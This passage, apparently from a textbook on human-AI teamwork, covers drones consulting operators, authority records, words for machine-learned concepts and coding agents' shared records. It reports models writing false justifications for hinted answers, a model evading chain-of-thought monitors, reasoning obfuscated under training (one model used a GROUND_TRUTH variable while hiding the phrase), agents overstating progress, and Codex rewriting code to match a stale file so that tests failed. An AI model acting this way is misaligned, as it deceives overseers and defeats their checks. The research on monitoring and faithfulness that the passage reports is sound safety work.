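Cleland-Huang and colleagues had only partly implemented the graphs when they described them, and they were still planning a separate component to detect and stop a tug-of-war. They estimate that commands to change the flight mode during a tug-of-war have to be issued in less than half a second. No operator can read an alert and respond that fast, so the priorities have to be set beforehand.

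### Decide whether to ask at all

The decision graph starts from the drone's doubts about its own judgement. A system can also consider whether the available person is likely to do better. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015), in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, adapted a model from security research that describes a person by three factors:

- Opportunity is whether the person can do the task now. In their example, an operator must be on site and not busy.
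- Willingness covers passing influences such as stress. They calculate it as 1 minus the stress level divided by 10, where stress runs from 0 to 10.
- Capability covers lasting qualities such as training, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above 0.8 counts as 1, a score below 0.4 is divided by 3, and anything in between stays the same.

If the operator has the opportunity, the probability of success is willingness multiplied by capability. An operator with a training score of 0.7 and a stress level of 3 has a willingness and a capability of 0.7 each, so the probability is 0.49. With a training score of 0.9 and the same stress level, the probability is 0.7.

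Cámara and colleagues applied the model to software that collects data from wind and solar power plants. When new devices overload it, the system can automatically activate another computer, which adds 80 data requests per second to its capacity. An operator working by hand can also redistribute the existing devices, which adds 150. But the operator takes longer and may fail. The system waits 50 seconds for the operator and then falls back on the automatic method.

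They used a model checker, a program that systematically examines the possible courses of events, to calculate each method's total utility for many combinations of stress and training. Utility combined performance (weighted 0.8) and cost (weighted 0.2).

| Method | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Always automatic | 112.75 |
| Always ask the operator first | 114.66 |
| Choose the better method for each combination | 118.17 |

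Asking the operator was better in 45% of the combinations, but never when the training score was below 0.4 or the stress level was above 8. Cámara and colleagues report that choosing the better method for each combination gives an average improvement of 7.94% over the worse one. The improvement over always using the automatic method is about 4.8%.

The averages also weight every combination equally, including untrained operators under extreme stress, whom few companies would put on duty. With mostly well-trained staff, asking would be the better choice more often. The results show how a system could reason about people, but Cámara and colleagues did not test the model on real operators, so its formulas for stress and training are still assumptions.

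### How much delay is too much?

A simpler calculation is enough for a single question. Suppose a drone that judges a sighting alone is right 60% of the time. If it asks, the operator replies in time in 70% of cases and is then right 95% of the time. In the other 30%, the drone decides for itself. The chance of a right decision is therefore:

`0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.665 + 0.180 = 0.845`

Asking raises the chance from 60% to 84.5%, a gain of 24.5 percentage points. In general, if *p* is the chance of a reply in time, *h* the person's accuracy and *m* the machine's, the gain is:

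`p·h + (1 − p)·m − m = p·(h − m)`

If a right decision is worth 100 points and a wrong one nothing, asking is worth 84.5 points and not asking 60. Asking is therefore better as long as the delay takes away less than 24.5 points. If replies take 8 seconds on average and the drone gives up after 20, the average wait is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 20, or 11.6 seconds. Asking is then better only if each second of waiting takes away less than 24.5 ÷ 11.6, or about 2.1 points.

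That calculation suits losses that occur whatever the decision, such as battery use and water left unsearched. But a delay may also make a right decision less valuable, because help reaches the victim later. In that case, asking is worthwhile if a right decision keeps more than 71% (60 ÷ 84.5) of its original value after the delay.

The limit changes quickly with the circumstances. In each case below, the operator is right 95% of the time after replying.

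| Situation | Reply in time | Machine right alone | Most that the delay may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70% | 60% | 24.5 points |
| Busy operator | 30% | 60% | 10.5 points |
| Better vision software | 70% | 90% | 3.5 points |
| Operator warned in advance | 85% | 60% | 29.8 points |

Asking several questions at once can also make a timely reply to each less likely. If three drones ask at once and the chance of a timely reply to each falls from 70% to 30%, the total gain is 31.5 points, only a little more than from one question alone. It may be better to send the most doubtful sighting first and hold the others back.

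The calculation assumes that the drone is as accurate on the unanswered sightings as on the rest. If people take longest to answer about the hardest images, the drone has to decide those cases alone. If it were right on only 40% of them, the gain from asking would fall to 18.5 points. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although missing a victim is much worse than following a log. Designers should work out the gain separately for sightings of people and of objects, and give the gain for people a much higher value.

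### Warn people before they are needed

The last row of the table shows the benefit of advance warning. If a drone is about to reach a bend where glare usually confuses its camera, it can tell the operator that a question may come within a minute, so the operator can finish a radio call and open the video. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a formal framework that uses probabilities to determine when such notices help. Its developers evaluated it on delivery robots, which leave people more time than a team of drones does.

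A warning interrupts the operator, sometimes for nothing. In the example, it adds 5.25 points to the expected value of a question. If only half of the warnings lead to a question, each one is worth about 2.6 points, so a warning is worthwhile only if the interruption does less harm than that. Warnings about predictable places, such as the bend, are therefore more useful than a general notice that help may be needed.

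### Fixed levels or authority for each task

Rules about one kind of sighting don't settle who decides about everything else. The traditional answer is to give the whole system a level of automation. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in 1978. In a well-known later version, at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, at level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores people.

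The case for a fixed level is that everyone can remember it. A team with six drones and five kinds of decision would otherwise have to track 30 separate assignments. Trainers can rehearse one arrangement, testers can check it thoroughly, and a relief operator can learn it from one sentence. A fixed level also can't change while people are looking elsewhere.

Critics object that one number covers too many different decisions. The 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens that contains the later version already recommended separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, recommended abandoning the debate over levels of autonomy. The scale also describes who may approve or veto an action, but not how long a veto lasts. In both 737 MAX crashes, the pilots could undo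 what MCAS did, but the program then did it again.

Assigning authority task by task lets a team match each decision to the person or machine with the relevant knowledge and enough time. After testing their airspace reservations, Cleland-Huang and colleagues no longer wanted a drone to ask permission for each new flight path, but operators still confirmed doubtful sightings. They had evidence about the flight path decision, so they could hand it over without trusting the drones with everything else. Playbook lets people make similar distinctions when they agree on a plan.

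The drawback is that assignments can change without people noticing. If drones take on more authority when an operator's workload score is high, for example, the rules change when the operator is least likely to read about it. A reasonable compromise is to assign authority by task and keep the assignments fixed during a mission, except for a few automatic changes that the team has rehearsed. For instance, an overloaded operator's questions could go to a named colleague before the drones start answering them.

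### What the record of authority must contain

Whichever arrangement a team chooses, both sides need to read it from the same record. Before the Lion Air crash, neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS, so the crew didn't know a program had the authority to move the stabilizer. The crew of the previous flight had stopped it by switching off the electric trim, but they didn't write this in the maintenance log, and someone returned the switches to normal after landing. The next crew therefore didn't know that switching off the trim had worked.

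A record has to cover each decision that both a person and the machine can make. For the drone with the low battery, an entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry for a critically low battery |
|---|---|
| Decision | Where the drone lands |
| Who decides | The pilot during manual flight; otherwise the autopilot |
| Fixed limits | No landing on people or roads |
| If nobody answers | After 3 seconds, the autopilot chooses the nearest safe landing place it can reach |
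| How to overrule | The pilot selects hover or a landing place; all manual controls stay available |
| How long that lasts | Until the drone lands or the pilot hands back control |
| What may reopen the decision | New evidence, such as water below; the autopilot reports it but does not act on it during manual flight |
| Who may change this entry | The chief pilot, before the flight |
| Who has confirmed it | The pilot, the ground station and the drone, each with the version number |
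| History | Each time one side overruled the other, with the time, the evidence and the result |

The fields on overruling would have settled the struggle that broke the drone's nose, because the pilot's first switch to hovering would have stayed in force and the autopilot would have had no authority to climb. Before takeoff, the next crew should use the history field to see every recent case in which a person overruled the machine.

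## Find words for what a learned system knows

The authority record for a low battery can list "water below" as evidence because the developers and the pilot both know what water is, and a developer can connect the word to a sensor. A drone that has learned from examples may have no category that matches the word. Its vision software is usually a neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers until its answers fit the training examples. Developers don't choose the categories that the network forms during training, and there is no word for one that groups wet rocks, glare and dark jackets. They need to work out what the categories are and which words could stand for them before the drone can report what it has found.

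*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. The machine's set includes ideas that no person has had. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, surprised expert commentators with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and players still discuss it.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines overtake people, though they accept that it may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up. They also suspect that many concepts people and machines seem to share would turn out to differ on closer inspection. Other researchers expect the gap to close by itself as AI models grow, since language models already write poems and emails much as people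 do.

### Put a layer of human words on top

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that AI systems need symbols to communicate with people, whether or not they need them for their own reasoning. They say the symbols should be ones people already understand. Without such symbols, people would have to learn the machine's internal representations, or both sides would have to exchange raw data such as marked images and recorded movements.

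Raw data suit some skills, such as circling a bridge, which an operator can show a drone more easily than describe. But stating the rule "don't drop the float if a boat is about to reach the victim" in a sentence is much less work than teaching it through data, because the operator would have to compare many recorded flights and the software would have to work out what the preferred ones had in common.

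To build the layer, developers first collect a vocabulary from users, documents and their own knowledge of the task. They then connect each word to the system's data. One way is to train a classifier, a program that determines whether a concept is present. Developers train it on positive and negative examples. For "boat near the victim", rescuers would label pictures as fitting the phrase or not. The labels should come from people who will use the phrase, because the classifier has to match their usage. For everyday words such as "tree", existing recognition software is usually good enough.

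The drone's network still makes the decisions. The software uses the words to build a simplified model of those decisions, as in Blackbox, an earlier project of Kambhampati's group. Suppose an operator asks why a drone didn't drop its float. The software simulates the action in many situations and looks at those in which the network allows it. If some include fog and some include people on the bank, but none includes a boat near the victim, the software can infer that the drop requires that no boat be there. Blackbox also estimates the costs of actions, so it can explain that a plan was possible but its cost was too high.

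People can also use the layer to give the system advice. In EXPAND, another of the group's projects, a person training a program marks its actions as good or bad and names the objects that mattered. Object-detection software finds those objects in the image and directs the program's learning to them, so the person doesn't have to outline them by hand.

Kambhampati and colleagues warn that the link between words and data is always imperfect. Suppose a classifier recognises glare in 90% of the images that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 images have glare, the classifier correctly reports 90 of them but also reports glare in 90 of the 900 clear images, so half of its reports are wrong. An explanation that uses the word "glare" can't be more reliable than the classifier behind it, so Blackbox includes the classifier's accuracy when it estimates how certain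 an explanation is.

### When the word is missing

An initial vocabulary is unlikely to be complete. If Blackbox can't explain a decision with the words it has, it treats this as a sign that a word is missing. It can then help a person supply the word, for instance by highlighting the part of the image that influenced the decision. Suppose a drone keeps avoiding one stretch of river, and fog, glare and boats don't explain why. If the highlighted area is a line of foam, an operator may recognise a weir, add the word and label a few examples.

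A gap in the vocabulary is harder to detect when the system is interpreting what people do. Suppose an operator steers a drone away from a heron's nest three times, and the vocabulary includes "tree" but not "nest". The software may conclude that the drone should avoid trees, and the mistake will not show until the drone leaves a wooded bank unsearched. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that systems should always keep some uncertainty about such interpretations. The drone could then ask the operator about the trees before avoiding them along the whole river.

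Sometimes people have no word to supply because they lack the concept. The system would then have to teach it to them, and Kambhampati and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from tutoring software.

### Teach people the machine's concepts

Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. They looked for ideas that explained why it preferred one sequence to another.

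They started with positions in which two late versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with weaker ones that it had considered. The network represents every position as a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers looked for another vector, *v*, that scored the chosen continuation at least as high as a rejected one at every step *t*:

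`minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t`

Here, z⁺ is the network's vector for a position in the chosen continuation, and z⁻ is its vector for a position in the rejected one. The dot multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in *v*, and minimising it sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept small. In this simplified form, a vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition, so a working version must require a minimum difference. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed.

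This method produces many vectors, and most are of no use to people. The researchers tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one. They trained it on positions that exemplified the concept and compared the results with training on random positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining vector better from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number in human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they did not seem new to people.

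Four grandmasters, among the strongest players in the world, then took a three-stage test. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study reports percentages, which can be converted to numbers of puzzles.

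| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster retreated a bishop immediately, while AlphaZero first moved it to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position, then retreated it to the same square. This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another grandmaster apparently didn't learn a concept about valuing space above material, finding AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missing it in a later one.

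All four grandmasters improved, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. The test with the earlier version of the program did include that comparison, so the evidence that the concepts could be taught is stronger for a machine than for people. However, the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, so their scores may understate what they learned.

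A rescue team could try similar lessons, in which operators study pairs of images, one that a drone went back to inspect and one that it passed over. The lessons take time, and afterwards operators may recognise the idea behind the drone's choices but still have no word for it in a radio call.

### Coin a word for the concept

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words for the concepts a system has learned. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". A good new word has to be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative.

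Their other reason is that a familiar word can mislead researchers. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the network's category matches the human one, which nobody should assume. If a drone's developers called its category for rocks, glare and jackets "blim" instead of "possible person", operators would at least know they had to learn what it covered.

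A language model converts each word into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim teach a model a new word by changing only this vector:

1. They add the word to the model's vocabulary, with a random vector or that of an existing word as a starting point.
2. They collect instructions that contain the word, such as "Give me a blim answer". Each comes with one response that has the desired quality and one that doesn't.
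3. They adjust the new vector step by step so that the model becomes more likely to produce the first kind of response. The rest of the model stays fixed.

A model trained this way behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent, so the method is safer than retraining the whole model.

The first experiments used Gemma, a small language model from Google. One new word made it follow requests for long answers, which it had never done on the test instructions. Another made its answers more varied. Without it, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when guessing a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Ten uniformly random guesses would have a 69% chance, and the new word brought Gemma much closer to that.

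In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven qualities on 2,100 examples each. They measured how much each word closed the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. They also asked Gemma what each word meant and tested its descriptions and synonyms as instructions in place of the word.

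| Quality of the answer | Gap closed by the new word | By Gemma's description | By its most common synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** |

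Gemma's answers were usually 787 words long, and the examples of short answers averaged 90. With the new word, its answers were about 55 words long, closing 105% of the gap.

Some synonyms changed models' behavior but would make little sense to people. After training on one-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the new word. When the researchers asked the original model for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different and stronger model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief", so an operator who read it in a report would probably misunderstand it.

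The method also lets people use the new words in instructions but prevents the model from using them in answers. People could use the words to give orders to a drone team, but the team couldn't use them in its reports. A stronger model may not need the training, since Gemini 2.5 Pro performed quite well when researchers put ten examples of a quality in the prompt.

### Does ordinary language already serve?

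New words seem most useful for qualities that people have no ready way to describe. In the table, Gemma's plain English descriptions worked nearly as well as the trained words, which partly supports critics who argue that existing words can describe any concept, if necessary at length. But all seven qualities in the table already have English names. A harder test in the same study used a quality that has none: answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability than to its usual ones. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt, and 67% of the time with a trained word. For "short", the examples did better, at 92% against 74%.

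Gemma's descriptions are also evidence that a model can sometimes describe what it has learned, since no one had trained it on definitions of the new words. Hewitt and colleagues relate this to earlier work by Betley and colleagues, who found that a model trained to make risky bets became more likely to describe itself with words such as "risky". However, a stronger model produced the descriptions in the table by condensing Gemma's answers to twelve questions into one instruction, and it may have picked up clues from Gemma's writing style as well as from the content of its answers.

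Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to find out how a model reached its decision. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2025, researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications.

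Requiring an explanation to mention the hint may be too strict a test of faithfulness. In July 2026 Zaman and Srivastava pointed out that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful under other measures. The low percentages therefore show that reasoning often leaves out an influence, but not that the rest of it is false.

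Evidence also suggests that models don't readily tailor their reasoning to an audience. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers told models to avoid certain words or follow other rules while reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the rules in 0.3% of long texts, and most of the models tested stayed below 10%. In their final answers, the models followed such rules between 38% and 69% of the time. GPT-5.2 noted that it had used a forbidden word, then used it four more times.

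Newer models may be better at getting past monitors that read their reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, concludes from Google's safety report that Argon can often do this when it has a motive, although evading the monitors hurts its performance on hard tasks.

Reading more of the reasoning doesn't always help either. The UK's AI Security Institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations in records of another OpenAI model's actions. In one simulation, it missed 19% of the violations, but it missed 51% when it also received the full written reasoning, Exame reports. OpenAI did not explain the difference or publish the number of records, and in other tests reasoning helped monitors find problems. The result still adds to the case for showing operators a drone's video before its conclusions.

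### What happens when a report affects the score

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. If a training score depends on that reasoning, the model may learn to write differently without acting differently.

According to the forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to this kind of scoring in about 8% of training episodes.

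Even if training scores only a model's final answers, the model may learn to leave things out of its reasoning. In the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for using the phrase "ground truth" in its final answers, but not in its reasoning. The phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning too, although the model still solved the problem by reading the answer from a variable called GROUND_TRUTH.

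Any self-adaptive system that learns from a score could run into this problem. Suppose a drone loses points whenever it reports that its images are unreadable. It can earn those points back by flying lower, but also by sending fewer reports. The designers should base the score on something other than the report, such as the ground station's own measurement of image sharpness. According to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, Google similarly avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning.

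### Find out whether both sides mean the same thing

An honest, fluent report can still mislead if the reader and the system use the same word differently. The difference can go unnoticed for a long time in everyday use. It might show up if an operator and a drone separately decided whether each of 200 images shows a "person in the water".

| Images | Number | Same answer from both |
|---|---|---|
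| Clear light | 150 | 147 (98%) |
| Glare | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| All | 200 | 177 (88.5%) |

The overall figure looks respectable, but in glare the drone evidently does not use the word as people do. Most missions in clear light would never reveal this, so the test images need to include cases where the two uses could differ.

Replacing a word with its definition, as the study of seven qualities did, is another useful test, but it can give false reassurance. Gemma's description of the word for wrong answers scored 127%, better than the word itself. The description called for random words, broken sentences and refusals to engage. Such answers are wrong, but a person asking for a wrong answer to "What is the capital of France?" would expect "Lyon". The definition passed because the score measured only wrongness. A second measure, such as whether the answers were complete sentences, would have separated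 the two meanings.

Combining or negating words can quickly expose a difference between what a person and a model mean by them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a word for answers that Gemma itself rated highly, then asked it for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" that. A person would expect a bad recipe. Gemma refused, writing that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. It had often given refusals its lowest ratings, so for it the opposite of "good" was closer to "refused" than to "badly made".

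Developers can also change the thing that a word refers to and see whether the behaviour changes. The experiments with hints work this way. If a drone attributes its low confidence to glare, a developer could also edit the glare out of the image and run the software again. If the confidence stays low, the explanation was wrong or "glare" covers something else. Schut and colleagues ran a similar test of the method behind their concept vectors, using strategic themes that chess players already have names for. When they shifted AlphaZero's internal numbers towards one of these themes, it solved more puzzles of that kind.

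People's meanings can change too. In *What Do You Mean?*, Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025) had 36 people discuss the meaning of words with a conversational program. Participants changed their own definitions in response to the program's suggestions, especially when it brought in a social situation. In one scenario, the program first linked a "good activity" for a visiting friend to "thrilling", then mentioned that the friend loved baking. This influence can be useful if the program brings up something relevant. But if operators adopt a drone's definition of a "thorough" search, the two sides will agree more and more while the search gets worse. A team should therefore write down what its people mean by a word before working with the system, and compare later answers with that.

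In *Private Etymology*, Ueno (2026) proposes keeping such a history for every word that a person and an AI system develop together. The record would include who proposed the meaning, whether the other side accepted or merely tolerated it, and when someone revised or retired it. Ueno's prototype covers only a small part of this, and no users have tested it. One of its rules that would suit a rescue team well is that the system's proposal alone can never change what a shared word means.

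## Keep the shared record true while the system changes itself

The history Ueno proposes for each shared word would have to cover changes in the system as well as changes in meaning. Suppose a rescue team and its drones agree in spring that "fog response" means descending to 20 metres. In summer, a developer asks an AI coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands by itself, to get better pictures in fog. The agent rewrites the response so that the drones stay at 60 metres and switch to thermal cameras. The operators' training, the explanation templates and the written fog rule were correct when people wrote them, but they are now wrong because they still describe the descent.

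A runtime model would show part of the change by listing the thermal camera as active, but it would not include the reason for the old rule. Perhaps the drones descended because a rescue helicopter uses the airspace above 40 metres in bad weather. If nobody wrote that down, the agent could not have taken it into account.

Coding agents have made this old problem worse. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of active projects on the code-sharing site GitHub showed traces of agent use by early 2026. Agents change code faster than people can read it. They start each session with no memory of the project, so they depend on written descriptions more than a colleague would. An agent that can't find a folder may create it, where a person would ask someone.

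### Intent debt and cognitive debt

Engineers call shortcuts in code that make later changes harder "technical debt". *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds two kinds of debt that can build up even when the code is good. Intent debt is the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons. The missing note about the helicopter is an example. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of how its system works. A drone team has cognitive debt if nobody on it can predict what the drones will do in fog, even if the documents are complete.

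Storey saw both in a student team that had been building a product quickly with AI. By week eight, simple changes were breaking unrelated parts. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

Each debt can cause the other, since newcomers can't form an accurate picture of a system whose purpose nobody recorded, and people who don't understand a system can't write down its purpose. Intent debt is often harder to repair, because the people who knew a reason may have forgotten it or left. Storey therefore recommends recording the reasons for a decision when making it. She also warns against having AI write the explanations, because a team can then have complete documentation without understanding the system.

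No one person has to understand everything. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a team understands and what its work requires it to understand. An operator needs to predict the drone's altitude in fog but can ignore how the software processes thermal images.

### Let the system adapt how people and agents work

In *Rethinking Software Development as a Self-Adaptive Socio-Technical System*, Cámara (2026) suggests that a managing system could watch for these debts. His earlier model helped a system decide whether to ask an operator for help. The new proposal applies the same thinking to the people and agents who build the software. It describes their way of working, or "development configuration", by five things that can change: the participants, their roles, their authority, the information they receive, and how others verify their work.

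The software and the configuration then adapt together. Evidence from changing the software, such as failed tests or an unclear requirement, may show that the current configuration no longer suits the task. If so, the system changes the configuration before continuing work. In Cámara's example, an online service must let users delete their personal data but must keep certain transaction records.

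1. A general-purpose agent explores the task alone. It can't determine why the service must keep the records, so the system brings in a person who can explain.
2. The answer shows that the task is risky, so a specialist agent writes the code.
3. Standard checks give too little assurance for such a change, so the system adds independent verification.
4. The code passes. The system may still ask for a walkthrough, in which a person goes through the change to understand it.

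Unlike most rules for involving people, including those for doubtful sightings, the last step applies when nothing has gone wrong. If agents complete every routine change alone, the team saves time on each one but gradually stops understanding its own service.

Cámara modelled the example as a Markov decision process in which each of the four stages has an option that uses fewer resources and one that is more thorough. The best choice depended on how ambiguous and risky the task was, and on the priority given to speed, assurance or human understanding. In some situations the walkthrough was the best choice even though the code had passed its checks. When saving resources mattered most, leaving everything to agents could be good enough. Cámara used synthetic probabilities and costs, chosen to express plausible relationships, so the results show that the argument is coherent but not how much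 a real team would gain.

A working version would need a way to measure human understanding, which the model represents as a simple variable, and would add another record to maintain. If the system can change who has authority over the database, the list of authorities may become outdated. A cautious team could let the system propose such changes but apply them only after they appear in the shared record.

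### The records in use now

Developers and coding agents already share several kinds of written record, and each goes wrong in its own way.

| Record | Contents | How it typically becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the software should do | Someone changes the code and leaves the specification alone |
| Instruction file | Commands, locations and rules that an agent reads at the start of each session | Files move, or a rule describes what the team wants rather than what exists |
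| Plan for approval | The steps an agent intends to take and the files it will change | The agent or the user departs from the plan |
| Progress report | What the agent did and checked | The agent overstates its work |
| Change log | Each change, sometimes with a reason | It lists what changed but leaves out why |

In spec-driven development, developers and agents write a specification before the code. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub projects. It distinguishes "implementation drift", in which the agent departs from the specification, from "spec decay", in which the code changes later and nobody updates the specification. Suppose the specification makes a login expire after 30 minutes and the code allows 60. This is drift if the agent wrote 60 by mistake, and decay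 if the team later chose 60. An automatic comparison finds the same mismatch either way, so it can't determine which number is right.

Specifications help most when they contain what an agent would otherwise have to guess. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people wrote small Python programs with ChatGPT-4o. One group wrote no specification, another filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs and acceptance criteria, and a third also had to list conditions that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties. Compared with no specification, the short template reduced failures on hidden tests by 8.7% and the long one by 47.2%. People who hadn't listed the additional items also overestimated how correct their programs were by about 23 percentage points.

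Newer models can fill many gaps in a specification. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the Kimi K3 model 2,700 times on five programming tasks. Cutting a full specification down to a short user story raised the cost by 29.7% but had no measurable effect on the share of tasks solved. Four of the five tasks had success rates of at least 98%, so a better specification could hardly have raised them. A stronger model can infer more from the existing code, but it still can't infer a helicopter route that the code doesn't contain.

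### Instruction files: useful maps, unreliable rules

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md have had little effect on how often agents succeed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents with and without such files. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant, and files written by AI lowered it slightly. The files increased costs by over 20% on average. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex and also found no measurable effect on correctness. In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agents lacked skill, not information about the project.

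These tests measured whether the code worked, so they would not show whether an agent had broken a rule that no test covers, such as a ban on flying over a campsite. Files may also help with facts that take a long time to discover. One project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, although this result comes from only a handful of tasks.

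The accuracy of the files depends on what they describe. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about the location of files and folders in 3,346 projects and estimated that only 2.2% were real errors. When code moved, developers corrected 61% of the statements this made outdated, mostly in the same change. Rules about which parts of the software may use which others were much less reliable, and they often describe the structure a team wants rather than the one it has. Of 184 such rules, 33 (18%) were already false when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed false.

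Agents tend to follow the instruction file even when the code contradicts it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested agents on 40 small, purpose-built projects in which the file required one convention and the code used another. Without further guidance, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex sometimes went further and changed the code that was already there so that it followed the file. It did this in a quarter of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those 20 cases the change made the project's tests fail. Xu and Wu attribute this to agents receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower.

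Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling agents to follow the code in such conflicts and report them. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. This instruction helps when a description is outdated, but it could do harm when the code is wrong. Ghimire and Damian found rules that had been broken from the start, and an agent that always trusted the code would copy those violations. A file should therefore mark each line as either a description, which the agent can correct, or a rule, which only its owner can change.

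Even a harmless-looking error can disable a check. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied a real project whose instruction file still listed the old test command after the tests had moved to another folder. Agents ran that command in 78 of 80 runs. It found no tests, but the agents had usually passed its output through a second program, which reported success. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the repair tested nothing. The agents noticed, found the tests and almost always fixed the bug, so the problem didn't show up in success rates. None of them corrected the file, so the wrong command was still there for the next session.

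### Plans, progress reports and logs

An approved plan limits what an agent may do only if something enforces it. The factory assistant that asked for approval before changing its model paused at fixed points. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied a longer sequence, in which the user approved a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list before any work began. Each task listed the files the agent could change. After each block of tasks, a supervising agent compared the project folder with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found an undeclared change.

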